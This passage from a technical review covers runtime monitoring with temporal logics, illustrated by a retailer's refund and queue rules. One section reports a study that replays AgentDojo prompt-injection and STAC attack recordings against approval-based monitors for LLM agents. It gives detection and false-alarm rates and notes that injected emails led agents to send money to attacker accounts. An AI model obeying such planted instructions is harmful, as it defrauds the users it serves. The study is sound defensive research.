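Metric first-order temporal logic adds data, such as order numbers, and time windows. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008), in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties*, give each position $i$ a timestamp $\tau_i$. With a time interval $I$, the formula $\varphi\,\mathbf{S}_I\,\psi$ holds at $i$ if there is a position $j \le i$ such that

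$$\tau_i - \tau_j \in I, \quad \psi \text{ holds at } j, \quad \text{and } \varphi \text{ holds at every } k \text{ with } j < k \le i.$$

The approval half of R1 uses $\mathbf{O}_{\le 24\,\text{h}}$, which is short for $\text{true}\,\mathbf{S}_{[0,\,24\,\text{h}]}$:

$$\varphi_0 = \mathbf{G}\,\forall o\,\big(\text{refund}(o) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}_{\le 24\,\text{h}}\,\text{approval}(o)\big).$$

### Rewriting the rule after each event

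One way to check a formula is to rewrite it after every event so that only the part still to be checked remains. This technique, *formula progression*, is also familiar from automated planning. Write $P(\varphi, \sigma)$ for what remains of $\varphi$ after the event $\sigma$. As *Decentralised LTL Monitoring* (2011) sets out, a trace that starts with $\sigma$ and continues with $w$ satisfies $\varphi$ exactly when $w$ satisfies $P(\varphi, \sigma)$. The main rules are

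$$
\begin{aligned}
P(p, \sigma) &= \text{true if the fact } p \text{ holds in } \sigma, \text{ otherwise false},\\
P(\varphi \wedge \psi, \sigma) &= P(\varphi, \sigma) \wedge P(\psi, \sigma),\\
P(\mathbf{X}\,\varphi, \sigma) &= \varphi,\\
P(\mathbf{G}\,\varphi, \sigma) &= P(\varphi, \sigma) \wedge \mathbf{G}\,\varphi,\\
P(\varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi, \sigma) &= P(\psi, \sigma) \vee \big(P(\varphi, \sigma) \wedge \varphi\,\mathbf{U}\,\psi\big).
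\end{aligned}
$$

The rule for $\mathbf{G}$, for example, splits "always $\varphi$" into "$\varphi$ now" and "always $\varphi$ from the next event on". The verdict is satisfied if the remaining formula becomes "true", violated if it becomes "false", and undecided otherwise.

A past-time formula needs one addition, because the remainder has to carry forward whatever later checks need from earlier events. Suppose the retailer's log records an approval for order 17 at 9:00, a refund on order 17 at 10:00 and a refund on order 18 at 10:05. After the approval, the remainder is

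$$\varphi_1 = \mathbf{G}\,\forall o\,\Big(\text{refund}(o) \rightarrow \big(\mathbf{O}_{\le 24\,\text{h}}\,\text{approval}(o) \;\vee\; (o = 17 \wedge t \le \text{9:00 tomorrow})\big)\Big),$$

where $t$ is the time of the refund. The operator $\mathbf{O}$ now covers only events after 9:00, so the added clause stands in for the approval that has already happened.

| Event | Check at this event | What remains |
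|---|---|---|
| 9:00, approval for order 17 | No refund, so the condition holds | $\varphi_1$ |
| 10:00, refund on order 17 | The added clause allows it | $\varphi_1$ |
| 10:05, refund on order 18 | No approval for order 18, so the condition fails | $\text{false} \wedge \varphi_1$, which is false |

The verdict changes to violated at 10:05, at the refund that broke the rule.

The last row needed only a small simplification, from "false and something" to "false", but other cases need more work. Suppose one rule requires a refund for every returned item and another forbids any refund after a fraud flag. A customer returns a jacket, and a fraud flag appears before the agent has paid the refund. Neither rule is broken on its own, but no continuation can satisfy both. The remainder contains $\mathbf{F}\,\text{refund} \wedge \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{refund}$, and a monitor that applies only simple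 Boolean rules will miss this contradiction and return "undecided". *The Infinite, in Finite Time* contains a computer-checked proof that progression gives exactly the right verdicts, provided the simplifier recognises every formula that is always true or always false. Practical tools often use a weaker simplifier because it is faster, so their verdicts can come late.

*Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for traces that end, such as single conversations. It uses a full check for contradictions and replaces "undecided" with two more informative verdicts, "currently satisfied" and "currently violated". At each event, the monitor rewrites the formula twice, once as if the trace ended there and once as if it continued. If the rule is that every complaint gets an answer,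 the verdict is "currently violated" after a complaint and "currently satisfied" after the answer. In the jacket case, the verdict is "permanently violated" as soon as the fraud flag appears, so staff have a chance to resolve the conflict before the customer complains.

### Time and memory

Each rewriting step takes time proportional to the length of the formula but can double that length. Without simplification, a formula could grow a millionfold in twenty events. Simplifying after each step usually prevents this, though it can fail on contrived formulas. Tiger and Heintz cite earlier work in which the growth caused no trouble in typical applications.

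The usual alternative is to translate the formula in advance into an automaton, a table of states and transitions. For a single order and without the time limit, R1 needs three states: not yet approved, approved, and violated. Checking each event then takes one look-up. The table can be hard to build, because the number of states can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

Winkler and colleagues compared the automaton method with their progression method on rules they had extracted with software from real business-process logs. Each formula joined all the rules from one log, and each run was limited to 180 seconds. Of 3,637 pairs of formula and trace, the automaton method finished 2,621 and progression finished 3,535. Running both in parallel, and switching to the automaton once it was ready, finished 3,577. On the cases that each method finished, the median time was 0.01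 seconds with the faster automaton tool and 0.19 seconds with progression. A retailer with a handful of separate rules can therefore build automata without worrying about computing time, while one that joins hundreds of constraints into a single formula may never finish building the automaton.

A monitor for rules with data also has to store that data. *From propositional to first-order monitoring* (2013) describes progression as easier to implement than a dedicated monitor but somewhat naive, since the formula can grow with every event even when its meaning stays the same. The 2008 algorithm of Basin and colleagues keeps tables instead. For R1, it would store each approved order with the age of its approval, update the ages at each event and delete entries older than 24 hours. At 1,000 approvals a day, the table would hold about 1,000 rows. Without the 24-hour limit, it would keep every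 approved order for as long as the service ran. Basin and colleagues proved that the memory grows at most polynomially with the amount of data in the log, provided only a limited number of events can share a timestamp.

### MonPoly

This algorithm became MonPoly, a tool that Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017), in *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool*, describe along with its pitfalls. MonPoly searches for violations, so the user gives it the opposite of the rule, without the outer "always" and "for every order":

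`refund(o) AND NOT ONCE[0,24h] approval(o)`

On the retailer's trace, the output would be the time 10:05 and the value 18. Leaving $o$ open means that an alarm identifies the order, so staff do not have to search for it.

MonPoly can also count, add and average over a time window. In an example from Basin and colleagues, no customer may withdraw more than $10,000 in 30 days. Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, so the tool reports her with a total of $12,000. It does not report Charlie, who withdraws $11,000 in total, because his two withdrawals are 40 days apart. The logic works with sets, in which identical entries count once, so the formula must also include each withdrawal's position in the log. Otherwise Alice's two equal withdrawals would add up to only $6,000. With the same operators, MonPoly could compute the weekly count of wrong refund decisions required for a statistical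 test of R3.

MonPoly accepts rules about the future only if they have a deadline. It can check "a manager approves each published report within six days", but it has to wait until it has read enough of the log to cover those six days. By default, it also assumes that nothing happens after the end of a log file, so a report published on the file's last day counts as unapproved. R1 avoids these problems because it refers only to the past.

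Rules like these can usually be checked even on very large logs. In a project with Google, MonPoly checked more than 26 billion events from two years of logs, after the team split the logs into slices that separate copies of the tool could process.

### Replaying recorded attacks

A fast and correct monitor may still be of little use against real misbehaviour. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested this on existing recordings. Nikolaos Kekatos also led the study of simulated agents for defence staff, but this team took its attacks from collections that other researchers use to test the security of agents.

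AgentDojo is a set of simulated tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. In the attacked runs, text that the agent reads while working, such as an email, contains a planted instruction. For AgentDojo, Kekatos and colleagues mainly used recorded runs of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls in which each step looks harmless until the last.

They wrote five general rules, each requiring an approval before a risky type of action:

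- deleting or cancelling something;
- switching off a protection;
- moving money;
- sending or sharing data outside;
- changing a setting or operating a device.

A script classified each tool call by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in the tool's name, and recognised approvals the same way. One STAC chain searches a database, reads a record, confirms the deletion and then deletes the record. The script kept only the confirmation, which it counted as an approval, and the deletion, so the rule did not fire. The rule did fire on another chain, in which data left the system without any approval.

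On STAC, the rules fired on the harmful last step in 347 of the 483 chains (71.8%). Two related monitors, VeriMon and DejaVu, gave the same result on all 347. VeriMon's algorithm has a computer-checked proof of correctness and DejaVu uses a different decision procedure, so this agreement is good evidence that MonPoly evaluated the formulas correctly. It doesn't show whether the formulas were the right ones, and the false alarm rate can't be measured on STAC because it contains no harmless chains.

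AgentDojo includes runs without an attack, so it can be used to measure how often the rules fire on harmless runs. At least one rule fired in 36 of 123 such runs. Attacks succeeded in 1,931 of 6,680 attacked runs, and at least one rule fired in 1,354 of those 1,931.

| AgentDojo tasks | Successful attacks on which a rule fired | Harmless runs on which a rule fired |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
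| Workplace chat | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| All | 70.1% | 29.3% |

The last column makes the banking figures less impressive. Thieves and honest customers both want a banking agent to move money, so a rule that fires on nearly every transfer catches nearly every theft. At the overall rates, if one run in a hundred were a successful attack, about 98 of every 100 alarms would come from harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues recommend using these rules to choose cases for human review, and advise against using them to block actions. In 52.4% of the successful attacks, a rule did fire before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier.

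The rates depend on the word lists. The list for approvals at first included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also matches the end of "Slack". Inviting a user to a Slack channel therefore counted as an approval and suppressed every later alarm in that run. Kekatos and colleagues found this and a similar error after they had seen results, and they reported correcting both. The corrections raised the detection rate from 61.6% to 70.1%. Under three other ways of sorting the tools, detection ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and alarms on harmless runs from 26.0% to 43.9%.

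The study also used recordings rather than running agents, so it does not show how many legitimate tasks a block would have disrupted or what an agent would have tried next. GPT-4o is now an old model, and current agents may be vulnerable to different attacks and take different steps to complete the same task. Even across the 22 models with recordings in AgentDojo, most of them no newer than GPT-4o, the detection rate ranged from 48.4% to 91.7%.

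### Why the logic reduced to spotting risky actions

Kekatos and colleagues trace the false alarms to the logs and not to the logic. Each rule fires when

$$\text{risky}(a) \wedge \neg\mathbf{O}\,\text{approved}(a).$$

None of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so the second half of the formula is always true and the formula reduces to $\text{risky}(a)$. A list of forbidden words would have produced the same alarms without any temporal logic. In terms of the sufficiency condition from the previous section, an approved transfer and an unapproved one look identical in these logs.

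Better extraction would not help with AgentDojo, because each run has only one user message, which sets the task. The agent then works alone, so no one can approve a step. STAC has more conversation. When Kekatos and colleagues searched the users' messages as well as the tool names, the number of chains with approval-like wording rose from 6 to 70, but only three had it before the harmful step, where it could have made a difference. None of the collections records clock times, so no rule with a time window could run on them.

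For comparison, they examined 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Its policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything, and 52.5% of the runs contain explicit permission before the change. Agent logs can therefore contain approvals if the task gives someone a chance to approve actions. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it cannot show how well the five rules would detect attacks in such logs.

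### Rules that use relations and timing

Some AgentDojo logs do show whom the agent was paying. In one pair of banking runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the honest run, the money goes to a supplier who appears among the past transactions. In the attacked run, it goes to an account number that occurs only in the text of an email. The tool names are the same in both, so a rule has to connect the payee with earlier events:

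$$\mathbf{G}\,\forall p\,\big(\text{transfer}(p) \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\text{known}(p)\big).$$

Kekatos and colleagues compared this rule with the general rule on moving money, using each alone. This rule lowered the alarm rate on harmless banking runs from 44.0% to 24.0%, but it also lowered detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. A similar rule for emails to unknown recipients lowered the alarm rate on harmless office runs from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%.

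These samples are small, with only 25 harmless banking runs. The payee rule fires only where the general rule does, so it could only remove alarms. Across 700 such runs from all models, it removed 75, a reduction of about 11 percentage points. Across all four kinds of task, using both refined rules with the other general ones lowered alarms on harmless runs from 29.0% to 24.2%, with almost no loss of detection. This is a real gain, but the rate is still far too high for a retailer to let the monitor block payments. Any such rule also depends on which records define "known", since records that an outsider can influence are weak evidence.

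Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to test time windows. One rule, which has the same form as R1, allowed a data export only if consent had been given in the past 24 hours. MonPoly accepted an export 12 hours after consent, reported a violation for one after 48 hours, and accepted one made 10 hours after consent was renewed. Other rules limited a device to two operations in six hours and let an authorisation expire after eight hours. All verdicts were correct, as they were on 1,400 further traces that the team generated to test the tool. Because the same people wrote the rules and the logs, these results confirm that the operators work as defined, but how often real agents act on expired approvals remains unknown.

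### What the log should record

From these gaps, Kekatos and colleagues derive twelve fields that every logged event should have. For a refund, they might hold the following:

| Fields | Content for a refund |
|---|---|
| `timestamp` | When the payment went out |
| `actor`, `tool`, `action` | The agent, the payment system, "refund" |
| `object`, `recipient` | Order 17, the customer's account |
| `source`, `trust_domain` | The system that supplied the details, and how far the retailer trusts it |
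| `approval_id`, `session_id` | The supervisor's approval, the conversation |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | "Paid", "refunded" |

The three attack collections record the tool and the action, and in some runs the object and recipient. They don't record clock times, approval numbers or states. Kekatos and colleagues consider these missing fields easy to add, because the software that runs a test already has them when the agent calls a tool. A company may find it harder. The retailer keeps approvals and payments in different systems, so someone has to make sure that the approval number is recorded with the refund.

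Once the fields are in place, monitoring takes little time or memory. On logs from the study, MonPoly processed between about 50,000 and 800,000 events per second and used at most 14 megabytes of memory. But the approval field stays empty if the agent never pauses for approval. For R1, the refund process has to include a pause in which a supervisor sees the proposed payment and can still refuse it.

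## Checking numerical signals when measurements are uncertain

R1 concerns events that either happen or don't. R2 concerns the length of a queue, so a monitor can report how far the desk is from breaking the rule as well as whether it has broken it. The formula for R2 is in signal temporal logic (STL), whose basic facts are comparisons between numbers. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, a description of a monitoring tool built at Toyota and the Austrian Institute of Technology, give its grammar as

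$$\varphi ::= f(x) > c \;\mid\; \neg\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi \vee \psi \;\mid\; \varphi\,\mathbf{U}_I\,\psi \;\mid\; \varphi\,\mathbf{S}_I\,\psi,$$

where $f$ computes a number from the measured signals $x$, $c$ is a constant and $I$ is a time interval. As before, $\mathbf{F}_I\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at some point in the interval, counted from now, and $\mathbf{G}_I\,\varphi$ that it holds throughout.

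### By how much a rule holds

The *robustness* $\rho$ of a formula is a number that is positive when the formula holds and negative when it fails. Its size is the margin. The main rules for computing it are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(f(x) > c,\, t) &= f(x(t)) - c,\\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\, t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t),\\
\rho(\varphi \vee \psi,\, t) &= \max\big(\rho(\varphi, t),\, \rho(\psi, t)\big),\\
\rho(\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\, t) &= \max_{s \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, s),\\
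\rho(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\, t) &= \min_{s \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, s).
\end{aligned}
$$

"Eventually" takes the best moment in the window because one good moment is enough, and "always" takes the worst.

For R2, the comparison $q \le 200$ has robustness $200 - q$. The window of 30 minutes includes the present moment, so the condition inside the outer $\mathbf{G}$ reduces to

$$\rho(t) = 200 - \min_{s \in [t,\,t+30]} q(s).$$

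Suppose the retailer reads the queue every ten minutes and gets 180, 210, 240, 220, 190, 170 and 160 between 9:00 and 10:00.

| Time | Queue | Lowest reading in the next 30 minutes | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 180 | 180 | 20 |
| 9:10 | 210 | 190 | 10 |
| 9:20 | 240 | 170 | 30 |
| 9:30 | 220 | 160 | 40 |

The robustness of R2 over these four times is the smallest value, 10. If the queue had held 205 cases at 9:40, the value for 9:10 would have been −5 and the desk would have broken the rule by five cases.

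The margin is measured in cases, so it doesn't reflect how quickly the queue recovers. A queue that falls to 190 after five minutes gets the same margin as one that takes 29 minutes, provided neither falls further within the window. A manager who wants early warning of slow recoveries needs a second rule with a shorter window.

A rule can also score well on a quiet day because its trigger never occurred. Suppose the agent's average reply time must drop below a minute soon after more than 50 messages arrive in ten minutes. If that rush never comes, the rule holds, but the result doesn't show how the agent copes with one. Yamaguchi and colleagues' tool offers a variant of STL in which the engineer marks each signal as an input or an output. It returns an infinite output robustness when a rule holds only because its trigger never occurred, so staff can discard those days.

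The value for 9:10 is not final until 9:40. A monitor can return "satisfied" as soon as the queue reaches 200, but a lower reading later in the window would raise the margin. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore rewrite rules about a limited future period as rules about the past and evaluate them at the end of the window.

A monitor can also miss a breach that occurs between readings. Tiger and Heintz prove that a monitor is certain to detect a breach of a simple limit only if the breach lasts at least as long as the longest gap between readings. The alarm then comes within one gap plus computing time after the breach begins. With a reading every ten minutes, the number of open cases could exceed a cap of 400 for nine minutes without an alarm.

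### Probabilities inside the formula

So far the queue length has been exact. Now suppose some customers write about the same order by both email and chat, and the software merges these duplicates only overnight. During the day the retailer has only an estimate of the true queue length, say 180 with a standard deviation of 10. Because 180 is well under 200, a monitor that uses only that figure returns "satisfied", as with the drone near the no-fly zone.

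ProbSTL, the language that Tiger and Heintz developed for drones, treats the value of a signal as a random variable. An engineer can then write

$$\Pr(q_{0|0} \le 200) \ge 0.99.$$

The second index is the time at which the monitor makes the estimate and the first is the time the estimate is about, both counted from now. So $q_{0|0}$ is the present estimate of the present queue, $q_{30|0}$ is a forecast for half an hour ahead, and $q_0$ is the raw reading. If the error follows a normal distribution with cumulative distribution function $\Phi$, the probability is

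$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{200 - 180}{10}\right) = \Phi(2) \approx 0.977.$$

The queue fails the 99% requirement but would pass a 95% requirement. With the same standard deviation, the estimate would have to fall to 176 to meet the 99% requirement.

The separate terms for readings, estimates and forecasts go back to P-MTL, a logic that Tiger and Heintz presented in 2016 in *Stream Reasoning using Temporal Logic and Predictive Probabilistic State Models*. In both P-MTL and ProbSTL, a formula is either true or false, and probabilities appear only inside the comparisons. The monitor can therefore use formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each reading, as in ordinary temporal logic. The time per reading is proportional to the length of the formula times the time needed to compute the probabilities, which is short for normal distributions. ProbSTL adds a formal definition of the signals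 and proofs that progression remains correct.

A probability of this kind applies to one moment. Tiger and Heintz point out that a signal with correct 95% intervals has a 72% probability of falling outside them at least once in 25 independent readings. Similarly, if the queue has a 99% probability of meeting its limit in each half hour, and the half hours are independent, it has only a 62% probability of meeting its limit in all 48 half hours of a day. A retailer that wants 99% for the whole day has to specify that separately.

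### Two drone simulations

Tiger and Heintz tested the idea first on a simulated drone that had to stay above three metres. It rose and sank between 2.7 and 3.7 metres every five seconds. An altitude sensor delivered ten readings a second for 300 seconds, and the standard deviation of its noise swung between 1 and 40 centimetres every three seconds. A Kalman filter, a standard method that weighs each new reading against a prediction from a simple model of motion, turned the readings into an estimate with an uncertainty. They compared four versions of the rule:

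| Version of the rule | Violations missed | False alarms while the drone was high enough |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reading above 3 m | 31.7% | 7.4% |
| Estimate above 3 m | 13.3% | 6.5% |
| Estimate above 3.784 m | 0% | 65.6% |
| Probability of being above 3 m over 95% | 0.15% | 18.7% |

The probabilistic rule works like a safety margin that is wider when the sensor is worse. It missed almost nothing and raised far fewer false alarms than the fixed margin.

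However, this comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the 95% rule. The fixed margin is 1.96 times the largest standard deviation, which corresponds to a one-sided probability of 97.5%, so it is stricter than the 95% rule even when the sensor is least precise. The drone also never actually flew above 3.7 metres, so the fixed-margin rule would have raised alarms constantly even with perfect readings. A better-chosen fixed margin would have done better than 65.6%, though it still could not have adapted to changes in the sensor's precision.

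The second test used a detailed simulator of a commercial drone, with 50 readings a second, to run five flights near the edge of a permitted area. One rule required a probability above 95% that the drone was inside the area now, and another required the same for one second ahead. Two more rules covered how it should return after leaving. The forecast can give the drone time to turn back, unlike a check of its present position. But on one fast approach, the forecasting rule raised an alarm even though the drone braked and stopped 1.5 metres short of the edge. The filter assumed roughly constant velocity, so it predicted a position well beyond where the drone stopped.

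Tiger and Heintz report no running times for the monitor. Their tests show what the rules detect, but they base their argument for the rules' speed on an analysis of the algorithm.

### When the probabilities are wrong

In the altitude test, the filter was given the sensor's exact noise level. A retailer would have to work out how noisy its estimates are, for instance by comparing each day's estimates with the count after the overnight merge. If the true standard deviation is 20 instead of 10, the probability of being under 200 falls from 97.7% to 84%, and a monitor that still assumes 10 would wrongly report that a 95% requirement holds. The same error occurs if the standard deviation is 10 but the estimate is ten cases too low on average.

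Tiger and Heintz address this by monitoring the forecasts too. They added a rule that at least 95% of the probability in the current estimate must lie within the 95% interval forecast a second earlier. The two flights with sudden high speeds violated this rule. They list three possible causes: the filter underestimates how quickly the drone can move, the controller lets it move too quickly, or an outside force such as wind is pushing it. A violation doesn't show which cause is responsible, but any of them is a reason to distrust the other verdicts. In the 2016 paper, they suggest that when people near a factory robot no longer move as predicted, the robot should stop, observe them, and improve its model before it resumes.

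One failed forecast proves little, because a correct 95% interval misses about one value in twenty. A retailer needs to measure the miss rate over many days, and stricter requirements take more days to check. In 100 daily comparisons, a correct 99% limit should fail about once and a limit that actually covers 97.7% should fail about twice, so 100 days are too few to distinguish them. Deliberately overstating the uncertainty is safer but produces more false alarms. Conformal prediction, which builds an interval from past forecast errors, doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it still assumes that the future will resemble the past.

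### Limits on the error instead of probabilities

It may be possible to bound a measurement error even when nobody can justify a probability distribution for it. In *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*, Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026) split a sensor's error into a fixed offset and a part that varies between readings, following an international standard on measurement accuracy. Their language, RLola, carries each part through the calculation as a symbol with a known range.

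The symbols matter when errors cancel. Suppose duplicates distort the retailer's count by the same amount all day, up to 8, and software delays add an error of up to 2 at each reading, so each count could be wrong by up to 10. If a monitor subtracts two counts to see how fast the queue is growing and simply adds their error ranges, it gets an uncertainty of 20. But the difference can be wrong by at most 4, because the error from duplicates is the same in both counts and cancels out.

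A live monitor with limited memory cannot use all this information. In an example from Finkbeiner and colleagues, a warehouse robot passes every check during its run because each measured position could be acceptable on its own. An analysis of the complete log shows that one position is acceptable only if the offset is positive, but a later position contradicts this. The retailer could run such an analysis overnight at little cost.

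Error limits give a stronger guarantee than probabilities if the limits are correct. In *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026) monitored a simulated robot arm with a method that never misses a violation as long as the true errors stay within their limits. Each reading adds new error terms, so the monitor must regularly replace the set of possible positions with a simpler and larger one, which causes false alarms. Choosing the replacement with the next few readings in mind reduced these false alarms. *pacSTL* (2025) computes such sets from data, and its guarantee holds with a chosen probability. For a queue, a hard limit is often difficult to justify because one faulty import can duplicate a thousand cases.

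### Estimating how often a rule holds

The probability that R2 holds for a whole day depends on how the queue develops from hour to hour, and can rarely be calculated with a formula. *Statistical model checking* estimates this probability by simulation. The retailer would build a model of the desk with random arrivals and handling times, simulate many days, and use the share of days on which R2 holds as the estimate.

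The number of runs follows from Hoeffding's inequality. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability with confidence $1 - \delta$, it is enough to take

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent runs. For an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this gives $\ln(40)/0.0002$, or about 18,400 runs. Halving the error quadruples the number. A computer can simulate that many days quickly, whereas the desk itself would need 50 years to live through them.

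Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, found that many tools use statistical methods with higher error rates than stated. Textbook 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contain the true probability 95% of the time only on average over all possible probabilities, and less often for some values. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution and achieves at least 95% coverage for every value. It also needs fewer runs than Hoeffding's interval for the same precision, about 9,700 in the worst case. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) contains a proof that the Clopper–Pearson interval always lies inside Hoeffding's, which explains the saving.

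Checking the interval after every run and stopping once it looks narrow enough breaks the guarantee. For example, if the first ten simulated days all satisfy R2, the simplest textbook interval has zero width, and the retailer would stop with an estimate of 100%.

A *sequential probability ratio test* does allow stopping early, because Abraham Wald designed it for that purpose in the 1940s. It decides between two claims about the probability $p$ that a run satisfies the rule, such as $p \le p_0$ and $p \ge p_1$. With $x_i = 1$ for a run that satisfies the rule and 0 for one that does not, the test keeps the ratio

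$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_1^{x_i}(1-p_1)^{1-x_i}}{p_0^{x_i}(1-p_0)^{1-x_i}}.$$

For error rates of about 5% on each side, the test accepts the higher claim when $\Lambda_n$ reaches 19 and the lower one when it falls to 1/19. With $p_0 = 0.3$ and $p_1 = 0.5$, each success multiplies the ratio by 5/3 and each failure by 5/7, so six successes or nine failures in a row from the start are enough for a decision. Mixed results take longer, and the error rates are not guaranteed if the true value lies between the two claims.

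All these guarantees apply only to the model. If the simulated customers write independently of each other but real customers all write after the same delivery failure, the estimate can be within one percentage point of the model's probability and still be far from the real probability at the desk.

### SENTIL

Quansah and Bonnah (2026) combined sampling with live STL monitoring in *SENTIL*, an open-source tool. Before use, an engineer supplies pairs of true and measured values, and the tool fits a distribution to their differences or ratios. During monitoring, it draws many possible true signals around the incoming readings and computes the rule's robustness on each. The share with positive robustness is the estimated probability that the rule holds. SENTIL also offers the sequential test. In 5,000 trials with the two claims used above and both error rates set to 5%, the observed error rates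 were 4.8% and 4.9%.

Much of SENTIL's speed comes from how it finds the lowest value in a moving window. It keeps a list of readings that could still be the minimum, and when a new reading arrives, it deletes any earlier ones that are higher. Each reading enters and leaves the list at most once, so the average work per reading does not grow with the window's length. On signals of 100,000 readings, SENTIL took between 8 and 17 milliseconds per formula, while Yamaguchi and colleagues' tool took between 280 and 941.

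Quansah and Bonnah also ran SENTIL in a self-driving car on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that costs about $55. Over two hours and 87 kilometres, it checked 60 rules 85 times a second. The slowest of 612,000 rounds took 11.1 milliseconds, just inside the limit of 11.8. The monitor reported 23 violations, but they give no count of false or missed alarms, so the drive doesn't show how accurate the monitor is. In a driving simulation, the car kept within its lane limits at a crowded junction while the estimated probability of avoiding a collision fell to 94%, below the required 99%. The monitor's alarm made the car slow down, and the probability recovered within two seconds.

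In the appendix's tests with 100 samples per estimate, SENTIL's default Wilson intervals contained the true value in about 94% of trials for most probabilities, below the 95% promised in the paper's opening pages. This fits Budde and colleagues' warning about Wilson intervals. SENTIL can also compute Clopper–Pearson intervals, which contained the true value in more than 95% of trials throughout, so a retailer that has to report a guaranteed level should choose those.

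### Latency, cost and backlog

Neither ProbSTL nor SENTIL has been tested on an organisation's records. The closest experiment is a SENTIL benchmark on a simulated chain of queues, which checks a rule limiting the length of each queue and the total waiting time. An older tool, UPPAAL-SMC, finished this benchmark in 0.09 seconds, while SENTIL took 1.21 seconds on ordinary processors and 0.29 on a graphics chip. SENTIL was faster on a model of engine control, taking 4 seconds compared with 102 for UPPAAL-SMC.

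The speed of checking hardly matters at a refund desk. A queue length recorded every minute produces 1,440 readings a day, so even the slower STL tool could check more than two months of them in under a second. Speed matters more for long simulations, but those can run overnight.

Checking backlog data often doesn't require probabilities. If the database count is exact, the probability that the queue is under 200 is either 0 or 1, and ProbSTL returns the same verdict as STL. STL is then the better choice because it is simpler, even though Jönsson and colleagues rank ProbSTL as more mature. Probabilities become useful when the count is an estimate, as with the duplicates, or when the rule is about a forecast.

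The agent's reply times are exact too, but they vary greatly between messages, and a normal distribution describes them badly. Suppose 98% of replies take one second and 2% take a minute because an order look-up stalls. The mean is 2.2 seconds and the standard deviation is 8.3 seconds. Under a normal distribution with these values, the chance of a reply slower than 30 seconds is 0.04%, but the actual chance is 2%. ProbSTL's definition allows other distributions, although Tiger and Heintz's implementation assumes normal ones. SENTIL can draw from past errors directly. For a rule such as "at most 1% of replies take longer than 30 seconds", counting the slow replies and testing their rate is simpler.

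Errors in cost estimates tend to persist. The retailer can estimate its spending on the model during the month from the amount of text processed and a price list, but it learns the true figure only from the invoice. An outdated price makes every estimate wrong in the same direction. If a monitor treats these errors as independent, its calculation will make them largely cancel over thousands of messages and greatly understate the uncertainty in the total. RLola's fixed offset suits this case better because if the price could be wrong by 5%, so could the monthly total, however many messages it covers. With an estimated $9,700 spent and a budget of $10,000, the robustness is $300, but an error of 5% is $485, so the retailer may already be over budget.

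## Predicting a violation before it happens

R2 gives the retailer's desk 30 minutes to bring the queue back to 200 cases. A monitor that waits for the deadline reports a violation too late for the desk to move more staff to the queue. *Predictive runtime verification* adds a forecast of the rest of the trace to the readings so far and checks the rule on the combined trace. Tiger and Heintz's one-second forecasts for drones depended on their filter's assumptions about noise and motion. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) relies instead on a record of the forecaster's past errors, so the forecaster can be any model, including a neural network that nobody can analyse.

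### From a forecast to a verdict

Suppose the queue jumps to 240 cases at 14:00, and the retailer's model forecasts 225, 205 and 180 for the next three readings, ten minutes apart. The lowest of these is 20 below the limit, so the forecast robustness of R2 is $\hat\rho = 20$. To find out how far to trust this figure, the retailer runs the same model on past working days, stops each one at 14:00, and compares the forecast with what happened:

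$$e_i = \hat\rho_i - \rho_i.$$

A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic. If the next error is at most $C$ with probability $1-\delta$ or more, then

$$P(\rho \ge \hat\rho - C) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

With $C = 15$, the lower bound on the robustness is 5, and the monitor can return "satisfied" in advance at the chosen confidence. With $C = 28$, the lower bound is −8, so the monitor cannot rule out that the desk will miss the deadline, though a miss is not necessarily likely. To predict a violation, the retailer also needs an upper bound, which it can get by applying the same method to the opposite rule. While zero lies between the two bounds, the verdict is undecided.

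### The quantile rule

*Conformal prediction* supplies the number $C$. Sort the errors from $K$ past traces, called calibration traces, from smallest to largest, and take the one with rank

$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 calibration traces and a failure probability of 10%, $C$ is the 180th smallest error.

The proof is to rank the new error together with the 199 old ones. If the 200 errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that they are equally likely to have occurred in any order, the new one is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks. It is therefore among the 180 smallest with probability 180/200 = 90%, and in that case it does not exceed $C$. The proof makes no assumption about the errors' distribution or the quality of the model. A poor model has large errors, so its $C$ is large. But the retailer has to train the model on days other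 than those that supplied the 199 errors, because errors on the training days would be misleadingly small.

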